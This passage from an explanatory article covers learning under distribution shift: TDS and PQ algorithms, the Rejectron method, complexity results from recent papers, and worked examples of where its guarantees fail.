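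An alarm doesn't identify which answers are wrong, though the inputs on which the classifiers disagreed early tended to be misclassified. Training the classifiers for too long ruins the test because they eventually disagree on nearly all inputs, including valid ones.

### Small shifts and computing costs

In testable distribution shift (TDS) learning, a learner must accept or reject a whole test set. Early TDS algorithms were efficient but could reject a test set after a tiny, harmless change. PQ algorithms rejected individual inputs, but even for straight boundaries their running time could grow exponentially with some power of the number of input dimensions.

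*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) improved both TDS and PQ algorithms. When the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve, its TDS algorithms accept moderately shifted test sets. Its PQ algorithms repeatedly remove regions that contain many test inputs but would contain very few valid ones. For a fixed accuracy parameter ε, the running time is a power of the number of dimensions. For straight boundaries with imperfect labels, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 when ε is 0.1.

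*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time further for several classes of rules. For rules such as "A and B, or C and D", with s groups of conditions, the exponent on d used to grow roughly as √s and now grows as the square of log s. If s rises from a million to a trillion, √s grows 1,000-fold and the square of log s grows fourfold.

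These gains depend on knowing the distribution of the training inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) links PQ learning without that knowledge to reliable learning, an older problem that researchers believe is intractable even for some simple rules. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that judging a whole test set is no easier than judging each input, at least when nothing is known about the distributions. An algorithm that rejects a test set must have found some difference between training and test inputs, and they show how to combine many such weak differences into decisions about single inputs.

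They also found that a learner can avoid this difficulty for straight boundaries if, before seeing the test set, it can request the correct labels of inputs it chooses. It can then learn efficiently without any assumption about the distributions. This is realistic only where an expert can label invented inputs.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The system imitates an expert and stops when policies that fit the expert's recorded actions give different next actions. It also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but these don't have to include the expert's actions.

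### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee doesn't protect any particular input. In the two-interval example, suppose the test set has only one input at 20, instead of 30 inputs there. The alternative rule now disagrees with h on only 1% of the test inputs, which is below the 5% limit, so Rejectron accepts the input and may label it wrongly. Lowering ε below 1% would catch it, but the theoretical limit on rejected valid inputs grows in proportion to 1/ε, so keeping that limit low would take more data. A bank deciding about one caller, or a doctor with one unusual scan, has no batch to examine. They need a single-input detector, which has no comparable guarantee.

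Rejectron can also fail badly if the correct rule is outside the assumed class. If an engineer assumes one interval and the correct rule has two, every classifier in the class may label the cluster at 20 negative when all 30 inputs are positive, and the unlabelled data would not reveal the mistake.

Small departures from the assumptions are costly too. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 2% of both training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can then guarantee to keep both errors and rejections below √(0.02/8), or 5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a more detailed limit. If the learner may reject a share η of valid inputs, its errors on test inputs are at most

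λ_test + (λ_train + e)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the error rates of the rule that does best on training and test data together, and e is the lowest training error in the class. With η at 5%, λ_test at 1%, and the other two error rates at 0.1%, the limit is 5% plus ε. If those two rise to 1%, it is 41% plus ε. An engineer can't check λ_test without labelled test data.

Lost information can break the same assumption. Suppose Rejectron receives only the toy network's fur feature and must separate cats from everything else. The dog has the same fur value as a cat, so a rule that fits the cats can't label the dog correctly. The correct rule is outside the class, so Rejectron would accept any number of such dogs as cats. Running Rejectron on the pixels could avoid this, but only with a class of rules rich enough to tell the animals apart, and a useful guarantee for that class would need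 far more data.
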